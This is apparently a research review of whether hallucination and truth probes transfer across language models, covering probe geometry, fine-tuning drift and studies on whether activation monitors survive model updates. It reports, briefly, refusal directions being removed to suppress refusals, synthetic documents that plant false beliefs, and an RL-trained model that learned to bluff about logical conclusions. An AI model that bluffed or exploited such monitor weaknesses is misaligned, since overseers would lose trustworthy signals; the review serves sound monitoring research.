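# Do hallucination and uncertainty probes transfer across language models?

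## What a probe reads and what it means for one to transfer

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that is false or that contradicts the document they are supposed to summarize. One way to detect this is with a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally and estimates whether a statement is false or whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong. The model stays fixed while the probe trains. Probes are tiny next to the models they monitor, so they add almost no computation, whereas other methods may need ten extra answers to the same question or a web search for every claim.

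A probe is trained on one particular model, but developers often fine-tune and replace their models. After each change, someone has to check whether the old probe still works or collect labels for a new one. Transfer also matters scientifically, because if a probe trained on one company's model works on another's, the two models may organize information about truth or uncertainty in similar ways. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders cannot read the internal numbers of a model they reach only through a web interface.

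### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. Probes usually read this vector from the residual stream, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines as the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. The length of the vector is the model's width. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares models whose widths range from 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

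A linear probe turns one such vector, h, into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, and w·h multiplies them pairwise and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. To train a probe, researchers collect activations with known labels and adjust w and b, usually by logistic regression, until p is high for one class and low for the other. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use this formula to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them, with a probe on a layer about 95% of the way up the network. They also train LoRA probes, which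 add small trainable weight matrices to the layers below the probe, so the text passes through a slightly modified version of the original network.

There is a simpler way to get w. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe and argue that it can follow the truth direction more closely than logistic regression. Suppose that activations also vary with another feature, such as topic, whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from topic, which helps separate the training examples. The difference of means has no such tilt. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark restore the tilt with the inverse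 of the within-class covariance matrix Σ, giving p = sigmoid(w·Σ⁻¹h). The tilt does seem to help detection. In all three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness was closer to the covariance-corrected direction than was the direction that best changed the model's behavior.

Some detectors use inputs other than the residual stream. The uncertainty head of Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, is a small transformer attached to a frozen language model. For each token, its inputs are the attention weights from that token to the few tokens before it (two to five worked best), taken from every attention head in every layer, and the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It uses these to predict whether a given claim in the answer is a hallucination. On biographies by Mistral 7B, a head with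 these inputs scored 64.2 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection quality, compared with 58.2 for a head that used only hidden states. Shelmanov and colleagues suspect that hidden states carry so much subject-specific information that a detector overfits to it.

### Early truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes without labels in an influential early paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each yes-no question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No," and searches for a w and b that give the two versions probabilities adding up to about 1, with neither close to one half. Truth has this property, and they reasoned that few other features do. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of their six models (the sixth had already trained on most of the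 test datasets), compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) constructed settings in which such unsupervised methods found some other prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false, such as the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34." They trained a small nonlinear network on a model's activations for five topics and tested whether it could classify sentences on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the larger models' activations evidently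 held information useful for this task that was harder to get from the sentences by other means.

Accuracy can understate how well a classifier ranks true sentences above false ones, because it also depends on the cut-off. In a follow-up test, Azaria and Mitchell used 245 sentences that OPT had generated. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier reading layer 28 labeled only 64% of them correctly, because it rated too many as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used a held-out portion of the sentences to pick a cut-off of about 0.88, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

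AUROC, the measure that most later studies report, depends only on how the detector's scores order the cases. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a wrong answer, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, such as a right answer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Layer 28's AUROC on OPT's own sentences was 0.76.

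A probe can have a good AUROC without detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark cite Levinstein and Herrmann's observation that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on statements containing the word "not." One possible explanation is that a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" can succeed by detecting that Paris and France are associated, which is also true in "The city of Paris is not in France." A probe can fail in this way on a new task even when the model stays the same.

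### Three labels that sound alike

A probe predicts whichever label its makers chose. The simplest label is whether a given statement is true. Marks and Tegmark use only this label, with short, uncontroversial statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." A person or a template supplies each statement and the model only processes it, so the label is the same for every model.

Other probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct. In *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers questions, each answer is graded right or wrong, and the probe learns to predict the grade from the model's internal signals. These labels depend on the model. Llama and Qwen get different questions wrong, so a probe moved from one to the other has to predict a different set of errors. The labels also depend on the grading method. For open questions, Srey and colleagues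 got the highest AUROC when another language model judged the training answers, and lower values when software scored them by word overlap. The entity labels of Obeso and colleagues have a similar weakness. Claude 4 Sonnet assigned them using web search, and on a test set it caught about 81% of the errors the team had planted and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unaltered entities.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of whether they are correct. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question, typically ten. They group answers that mean the same thing, putting two in one cluster if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. They then compute the entropy over the clusters, which in its simplest version is H = −Σ p(k) ln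 p(k), where p(k) is the fraction of answers in cluster k. If all ten answers fall into one cluster, the entropy is 0.

Three hypothetical models, each with ten sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", show how the labels can disagree. Each model's main answer is the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

| Sampled answers | Main answer | Is "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true? | Is the main answer correct? | Semantic entropy |
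|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | Canberra | No | Yes | 0 |
| Sydney 10 | Sydney | No | No | 0 |
| Canberra 5, Sydney 3, Melbourne 2 | Canberra | No | Yes | 1.03 |

The model that always answers Sydney has entropy as low as that of the model that is always right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with consistent mistakes, such as misconceptions learned from training data. It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

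The distinction also shows up in how models behave. Sadeghi and Becker took questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset, that a model never answered correctly in six tries, and separated the errors it kept repeating from those that varied. They then shifted the activations in the direction associated with "unknown." Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on the varying errors and by only 2 to 5 points on the repeated ones.

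Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained linear probes to predict from a single activation whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training them requires no answer key. When Llama-2-7B was given a passage containing the answer to each question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained with such passages. Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself and so should be easier to find in activations than correctness, which depends on outside facts. Their results give this some support, because entropy probes and correctness probes detected errors about equally well on familiar tasks, but entropy probes scored 2 to 10 AUROC points (hundredths)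 higher on new tasks, depending on the model. The implications for transfer between models are less clear, since a property internal to one model may well take a different form in another.

### Why the weights cannot simply be copied

The weights w and bias b of a probe trained on model A often can't be applied directly to model B, because the two models' activations have different widths. For example, a list of 4,096 weights has no dot product with an activation of 2,048 numbers. Even when the widths match, a more serious problem remains.

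Suppose two models have activations with only two coordinates. In model A, true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). In model B, true statements lie at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). A's probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so it scores A's true statements 1 and false ones −1. On B, it scores true statements 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 and false ones 1×0 + 0×(−1) = 0. Every statement gets p = 0.5, and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The copied probe measures along the wrong axis, and its failure is not evidence that B lacks the information, since a probe with w = (0, 1) would separate B's true and false statements perfectly.

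Model B's activations here are model A's rotated by a quarter turn. Mapping each B activation (x, y) to (y, −x) undoes the rotation, so A's probe works again.

Real models are in much the same position. Training starts from random numbers, and nothing in it gives coordinate 17 the same meaning in two separate runs. In principle, one could rotate all of a network's activations, adjust its weight matrices to compensate, and get the same text out. Directions are also unlikely to align by chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/64 in magnitude.

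Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have residual streams of width 4,096, but Bakker and Louizos point out that streams of equal width can still use different coordinates. Their probes read an activation's angular distances to the activations of a shared set of example texts, called anchors, instead of its raw coordinates. Those angles stay the same if all of a model's activations are rotated together.

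Transferring a probe between models requires matching the layer as well as the direction. OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b have the same width and number of layers, but when Azaria and Mitchell trained separate classifiers for the two models, they got their best results on the true-false sentences from layer 20 in OPT and layer 16 in Llama.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use the word for several procedures that move quite different things from one model to another.

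Sometimes only text passes between the models. One model, the generator, writes an answer. Another model, the reader, processes that answer, and a probe trained on the reader's activations scores it. Obeso and colleagues report that their probes reliably detect hallucinations in other models' outputs this way. The two models' activation coordinates don't need to match, because the probe is used only on the reader's activations. For the same reason, success provides no information about the generator's activations.

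A more literal kind of transfer applies a probe's unchanged weights to a fine-tuned descendant of the original model. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, so the descendant starts with its parent's weights and coordinates. Copying w and b therefore makes sense, but how well it works depends on how far the extra training has shifted the activations. The activations do shift. Bakker and Louizos found that standard probes held up less well after model updates than probes on anchor distances.

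A probe needs some form of translation to move between unrelated models. This can be a set of common coordinates, such as distances to anchors, or an adapter, which is a learned map from one model's activations to another's. Sadeghi and Becker fit a linear map between pairs of models on neutral sentences, without truth labels, and use it to transfer the probe. In the two-dimensional example, the quarter turn is the map, and it converts w = (1, 0) into w = (0, 1). If an adapter is trained with labels from the target model, the one that receives the probe, some of the success is ordinary training on the target. Frozen transfer is the stricter case, in which the probe keeps what it learned on its source model and is not retrained on the target's labels.

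Finally, a method may "transfer" in the sense that the same training recipe works on a new model, without carrying over any weights. Kossen and colleagues repeated their recipe on five models, and Shelmanov and colleagues trained separate heads for Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. Such results show that each model contains a signal a detector can learn to read, but not whether the signals resemble one another. Models A and B in the example would both pass this test even though their probes are at right angles. An intermediate case is reusing the labeled text. Obeso and colleagues found that annotated responses from one model can be used to train effective probes on others.

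For someone who only needs a working detector, training a new probe on each model by the same method may be good enough. Srey and colleagues saw only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labeled examples, and Shelmanov and colleagues put the cost of labeling one model's responses to 3,300 biography prompts at around $100. Frozen transfer is more useful where labels are hard to get, and it is much more informative about whether two models have anything in common.

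### How much of a probe survives the move

An AUROC of 0.74 on a new model could be a triumph or a disappointment, depending on what a probe trained on that model can do. Sadeghi and Becker and Bakker and Louizos both report the share of above-chance performance that a transferred probe keeps:

share kept = (transfer AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a probe trained on the target model scores 0.90, a transferred probe scores 0.74, and guessing scores 0.5. The transferred probe is 0.24 above chance and the target's own probe is 0.40 above chance, so the transferred probe retains 60% of the above-chance performance. Dividing the raw scores gives 82%, which overstates transfer because it includes the 0.5 that guessing would score. Measured from chance, a transferred probe that performs no better than guessing retains 0%, and one that beats the target's own probe scores above 100%.

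Before running their tests, Sadeghi and Becker chose to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak, which they describe as round values rather than estimates. Their linear maps kept 81% to 91%. Bakker and Louizos report at least 85% on average for probes on anchor distances. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks and denominators differ. Bakker and Louizos divide by a same-model probe that also reads anchor distances, while Sadeghi and Becker divide by one that reads raw activations.

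A transferred probe can also keep a high share because the target's own probe is weak. If the target's own probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.60, a transferred probe at 0.59 keeps 90% of its advantage over chance but is still close to useless, so the share should be reported with the raw AUROC. Neither number shows whether the old cut-off still works. A transferred probe may rank a new model's answers almost as well as before while all its scores drift upward, and its users would then need some labeled answers from the new model to choose a new cut-off.

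## Reusing a probe on fine-tuned versions of the same model

A frozen probe transfers most easily to fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, because they start from that model's coordinates. The most common fine-tuned versions come from post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by further training to favor good answers over bad ones. If a truth probe still works after post-training, a developer can train it once on the base model and reuse it for every assistant built from that model.

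### Truth probes before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with six sets of short true and false statements. For each set, they trained a difference-of-means probe on the other five, using the base model's layer-12 activations at the last token. They then applied the probe unchanged to two descendants, a version with supervised fine-tuning only and Meta's fully post-trained Instruct model, and compared it with a probe trained the same way on each descendant. The table gives accuracy in percent.

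| Statements about | Base model, own probe | Supervised-only model, own probe | Supervised-only model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
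| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

The base model's probe did about as well on each fine-tuned model as that model's own probe. On the Instruct model, it ranged from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better, averaging 0.6 points better. The base probe can do better because neither probe was trained on the test topic, so the model's own probe doesn't set an upper limit. Some of the gaps are also very small, such as the 2.3-point loss on animals, which is about four statements out of 164.

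Oddly, the base probe scored higher on the cities statements in the Instruct model (96%) than in the base model (81%). Post-training seems to have made these statements easier to separate along the probe's direction.

Results were similar for Mistral-7B, where the base model's probe scored between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better than the Instruct model's own probe. Du and colleagues also tried a supervised-only version of Mistral but dropped it because performance on these datasets was close to random guessing. The evidence therefore comes from three fine-tuned versions of two base models, tested on simple, undisputed statements.

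Du and colleagues also tested whether the truth direction affects what the model does. They had the models label statements TRUE or FALSE, and added or subtracted the direction in the middle layers to flip the answer. Their score is the fraction of the largest possible change that steering achieves. For example, if the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages −0.8 on false statements and steering raises it to 0.64, the rise is 1.44. The largest possible rise, from −0.8 to 1, is 1.8, so the score is 1.44/1.8 = 0.8.

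The Instruct model's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88 on that model, depending on the dataset, and the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. The two effects never differed by more than 0.04 on the same dataset. Given the statement that Paris is in France, the Instruct model switched its answer from TRUE to FALSE with near certainty under either direction.

Du and colleagues conclude that the truth direction forms mostly during pre-training and that post-training leaves it largely unchanged. However, they tested the probe only from base model to descendant, and another of their experiments suggests that transfer from descendant to base could be harder. When they copied activations carrying factual knowledge from a base model into its descendant, the descendant's answers almost always changed accordingly. Copying from descendant to base often had no such effect. Post-training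 apparently keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

### Refusal and confidence change more

Truth may be a favorable case for transfer because a base model already needs information about facts to predict text, whereas models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in much the same way as the truth direction, by subtracting the average activation over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones. They then tried to suppress refusals by removing this direction from a model's activations.

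Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98% of the harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8% of them. The base model's direction probably had less effect because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its activations contained little refusal behavior to find.

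The degree of failure varied. The base direction made the supervised-only Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, while removing the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. This looks like a fairly good result, although Du and colleagues count it as unsuccessful transfer.

Post-trained models also differ from their base models in confidence, meaning the probability they give to the tokens they produce. Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons cause this difference. These neurons make the distribution over next tokens sharper or flatter without changing which token is most likely. Du and colleagues identified the ten clearest examples in each model and compared five pairs of base and post-trained models. In every pair, at least eight of the ten neurons were the same, with almost the same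 properties. Entropy neurons therefore cannot account for the change in confidence, and its cause remains unknown.

The success of truth probes on fine-tuned models is weak evidence that a probe for semantic entropy would still work after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's confidence but not facts such as the location of Paris. Even for falsehood, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophantic lying (changing an answer to agree with the user) further from those of other kinds.

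### Which attention heads carry the signal

Du and colleagues probed the residual stream as a whole, while Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, probed individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. Choi and colleagues gave each model a context (a passage of text or an image), a question and an answer, and trained a linear probe on each head to predict whether the answer was truthful or hallucinated. Most hallucinated answers contradicted the context. A head's truth score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

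They then compared the scores of related models, head by head. One lineage was Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and two descendants that also accept images, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. Another was Qwen2.5-7B and two multimodal descendants. Within a lineage, scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 when the probes for both models used comparable data, and at 0.51 to 0.64 when Vicuna's probes used different data from its descendants' probes. Vicuna's scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.08 with those of Mistral-7B, which another company trained separately.

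This is a weaker kind of transfer than reusing a probe, because Choi and colleagues trained new probes on every model and compared only how well they worked. They also used the scores to make models stick more closely to the context, by amplifying each head's output according to its score. With Vicuna's scores, the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%, while LLaVA-1.5's own scores lowered it only to 21.6%. The benefit was less clear on yes-or-no questions about objects in images, where using the base model's scores changed the accuracy of the four multimodal models by between −0.6 and +2.2 points.

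The near-zero correlation with Mistral is much harder to interpret than the high correlations within a lineage. Choi and colleagues take it to mean that truthful heads are specific to a lineage, but the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Suppose one layer has four heads with truth scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. If we swap the second and third heads, together with the weights that handle their outputs, the network computes the same function. But the scores are now 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and their correlation with the original list is 0.

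Fine-tuning preserves head numbering, but there is no reason for equivalent heads in two separately trained models to have the same numbers. A near-zero correlation is therefore expected even if Mistral has close equivalents of Vicuna's best heads under other numbers. The result is still slightly informative because these differences in numbering occur only within a layer, so some correlation should have remained if both models' best heads were strongly concentrated at the same depths.

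Comparing weights has the same problem. Attention-head weights differed by about 0.03 on average between Vicuna and its fine-tuned versions, which is good evidence that fine-tuning barely altered the heads. The average difference between Vicuna and Mistral was 1.01, but it would also be large between two networks that had the same heads in a different order.

Choi and colleagues add that truthful heads survive fine-tuning because they tend to be in the middle and later layers, where it changes the weights least. In LLaVA-1.5, 80% of the top 20 heads were in layers 10 to 31. However, those layers are 69% of the model's layers (22 of 32), so the top heads are only slightly concentrated there.

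It is also unclear whether the scores belong to single heads. An appendix describes taking the measurement after the output projection, a matrix that mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and then splitting the result into as many pieces as there are heads. If that description is accurate, each piece is a block of coordinates with contributions from every head. The similarity within a lineage would still be real, since fine-tuned models keep their parent's coordinates, but it would not show that particular heads specialize in truth.

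In another appendix, Choi and colleagues tested whether Vicuna and Mistral have similar information in different coordinates. They paired the two models' head probes by number and found the single rotation that best aligned Vicuna's probe weights with Mistral's (orthogonal Procrustes alignment). They then ran the rotated Vicuna probes on Mistral and compared the scores with Mistral's own. The rotation raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31, and they concluded that the two families partly share the information but express it differently.

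The 0.31 could be too low because the rotation cannot reorder heads and so probably misses some of the similarity. It could also be too high, because Choi and colleagues fitted the rotation to probes already trained on labeled Mistral activations and tested it on the same heads. Some of the improvement may come from the fitting, and they did not repeat the procedure with shuffled heads to measure how much.

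### Why a rotated direction can still classify

Tsatsos (2026) measured how far fine-tuning rotated a single direction in the model's activation space and how much performance a frozen probe lost as a result (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). The probes detect harmful requests, not truth, but the geometry is the same for any linear probe.

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of each. One was the developer's instruct model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model, a form of distillation. The prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark that matches dangerous requests with safe ones containing the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing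 a Python process. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. The probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

In the earlier example with two coordinates, the truth direction turned by 90 degrees and the copied probe was reduced to guessing. A turn of 30 degrees is far less harmful. Picture the safe and unsafe prompts in the new model as two round clouds of points with the same spread, whose centers lie a distance D apart. The ideal probe direction runs straight from one center to the other. A probe whose direction is off by an angle θ measures only part of that distance:

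measured distance = D cos θ

Because the clouds are round, their spread is the same in every direction, so the frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, measured in units of that spread. This fraction is 0.87 at 30 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees.

To see what this does to the AUROC, let d be the distance between the centers divided by the spread. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

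AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A same-model probe with an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces d to 1.81 and the AUROC to 0.90. It takes a rotation of 60 degrees to bring the AUROC down to 0.77.

The distilled Llama model comes close to this prediction. Its own probe scored 0.930 and its direction had turned by 35 degrees, so the formula predicts about 0.89 for the frozen probe, which actually scored 0.897. In all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept somewhat more of the separation than cos θ implies (0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.86). Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to w and so did not affect the probe. This explanation is tentative because it rests on four models and the instruct models did not show the same pattern.

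The changes in AUROC make transfer look slightly better than it was, because they compare each probe with its score on the base model, and the successors were easier to classify. On XSTest, the frozen probes kept 92% to 98% of the above-chance performance of the successors' own probes. The shortfall could be larger on other prompts. On OR-Bench, which Tsatsos did not use for training, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from 0.669 on the base model to 0.693 on the instruct model, but the instruct model's own probe reached 0.752. The frozen probe therefore kept only 77% of that probe's above-chance performance.

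Cut-offs transferred less well than rankings. With the same cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The probes may also be partly detecting alarming language, which every model in a lineage would represent. A text-only baseline scored 0.640 on OR-Bench, not far below the weakest probe.

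These results seem to conflict with the refusal experiment, since Du and colleagues also subtracted activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones. For the same pair of Llama models, Tsatsos found a rotation of only 24 degrees and no loss of accuracy. The two studies used different prompts, and Du and colleagues picked the layer and token position where each direction had the most effect on refusals. The findings may still be compatible if both models represent harmfulness in similar ways and post-training creates a new link from that representation to refusal. A probe would then transfer even though steering does not.

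### Updates that make a probe unreliable

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses. It also used safety probes, which do not measure truth. They detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse (the monitor labeled refusal-compliance). Duan trained the probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned, and froze the probes while updating the models in twelve ways. The study covered 2,520 cases, each a combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

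Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, barely affected probe performance. Only about 2% of the 840 quantization cases lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, reduced performance much more. About 43% of the LoRA cases lost at least 0.05, and 14% fell below 0.70. Merging the added matrices into the model's weights made no real difference. Applying LoRA to a quantized model raised the share losing at least 0.05 to 54%.

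Duan attributes this contrast to the different purposes of the two procedures. Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behavior and barely changes its activations, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change behavior, and even small added matrices can rotate the activations enough to cause errors in a frozen probe.

The 43% is not the chance that a well-chosen probe will fail, because Duan counted six layers separately, including some that a developer might never use, and trained five versions of each probe on overlapping data. The failures also depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information cases had large losses, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probe used XSTest, as did Tsatsos's probes, so the choice of task probably explains much of the difference between the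 two studies. The amount of training does not explain the difference, since distillation on 800,000 examples is a heavier intervention than LoRA.

When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, the median probe regained 98% of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still in the activations. Duan also recovered accuracy without new labels by running the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

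Duan's definition of a repair is lenient. A case counts if it regains half of the lost AUROC or rises above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.68 would count at 0.71. Typical results were much better. Personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 after fine-tuning and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The method requires a copy of the old model, which a developer normally has. Another option is to train the probe on anchor distances from the start, as Bakker and Louizos did.

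Realignment may not always be enough to restore a probe's performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task, using probes that detected information in the prompt rather than truth. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so almost half of the decline remained even with retraining. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, however, models trained with reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their base models, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

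Fine-tuning can also change how well a same-model probe detects hallucinations. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) retrained linear probes after LoRA and similar kinds of fine-tuning, and some performed better than before while others performed worse.

### When fine-tuning changes what the model treats as true

A frozen truth probe can also lose accuracy because fine-tuning has changed what the model treats as true. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, studied models fine-tuned on synthetic documents written to make a model accept invented claims. They trained truth probes on the unmodified model using ordinary factual statements, then applied the probes to statements about whether various people, companies and objects exist.

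On the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the probes separated real entities from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents lowered this to 0.65. The AUROC was 0.75 when Nutter and colleagues instead fine-tuned the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model, a procedure they call grafting. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC fell by at most 0.02 with either method.

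The Qwen result may reflect a change in the model's beliefs rather than another stale probe. The model's answers also changed after fine-tuning, even about entities unrelated to the documents. It gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before fine-tuning and 55% afterward, or 25% with grafting. A probe that perfectly tracked the model's beliefs would also rate Harry Potter as more real, so its AUROC against the facts would drop. Realigning the activations would be the wrong remedy in that case, because the probe would be correctly detecting a change in the model.

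A probe can also keep working after fine-tuning changes the model's answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, rewarding it for claiming, without proof, that a conclusion followed from the given facts. Under some reward settings, the model learned to bluff by claiming this even when the conclusion did not follow. A linear probe trained before the reinforcement learning could still detect from the bluffing model's activations whether the conclusion followed.

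## Detecting hallucinations in text that another model wrote

Fine-tuning can break a frozen probe because it changes the activations that the probe reads. One way to avoid this is to keep the probe on its original model, the reader, and run other models' text through that model. The reader processes the question and answer in one extra pass, without generating anything. Because this requires only the text, it works even for a generator such as GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot see.

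The generator affects the score only through the words of its answer. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, one model always answered "Canberra" and the other did so half the time, but their main answer was the same, so any reader would give both answers the same score. A reader can detect a generator's uncertainty only if it shows in the text, for example as vague wording.

### Labeling the entities in long answers

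Obeso and colleagues ran the largest test of this design, aiming to flag errors in long answers that mix true and false claims. They asked models for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out names, dates, citations and similar entities, searched the web for each one, and labeled it supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The team counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so a real but obscure citation could be misclassified.

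The labels are usable but noisy. Besides the test with planted errors, a human annotator checked 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them. When Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 4 Sonnet as the annotator for a sample of test answers, the probes' AUROC rose by only about 0.01. The choice between these two annotators therefore matters little, but both come from the same developer and may well make some of the same mistakes.

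The probes score every token as it appears, and an entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. This suits errors that depend on a single token, as in "born in 2002," where only the last digits may be wrong. Training starts by penalizing mistakes on every token and gradually shifts to penalizing mistakes only in each entity's highest score, so the probe learns to react to the token that determines whether the entity is wrong.

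Obeso and colleagues used five models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. On long answers by the two Llama models, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 and 0.87, LoRA probes reached 0.89 and 0.90, and semantic entropy reached only 0.72 and 0.71. The researchers trained these Llama probes on about 25,000 labeled answers from all five models. For Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, only 2,000 of each model's own answers were available for training, but the LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.89.

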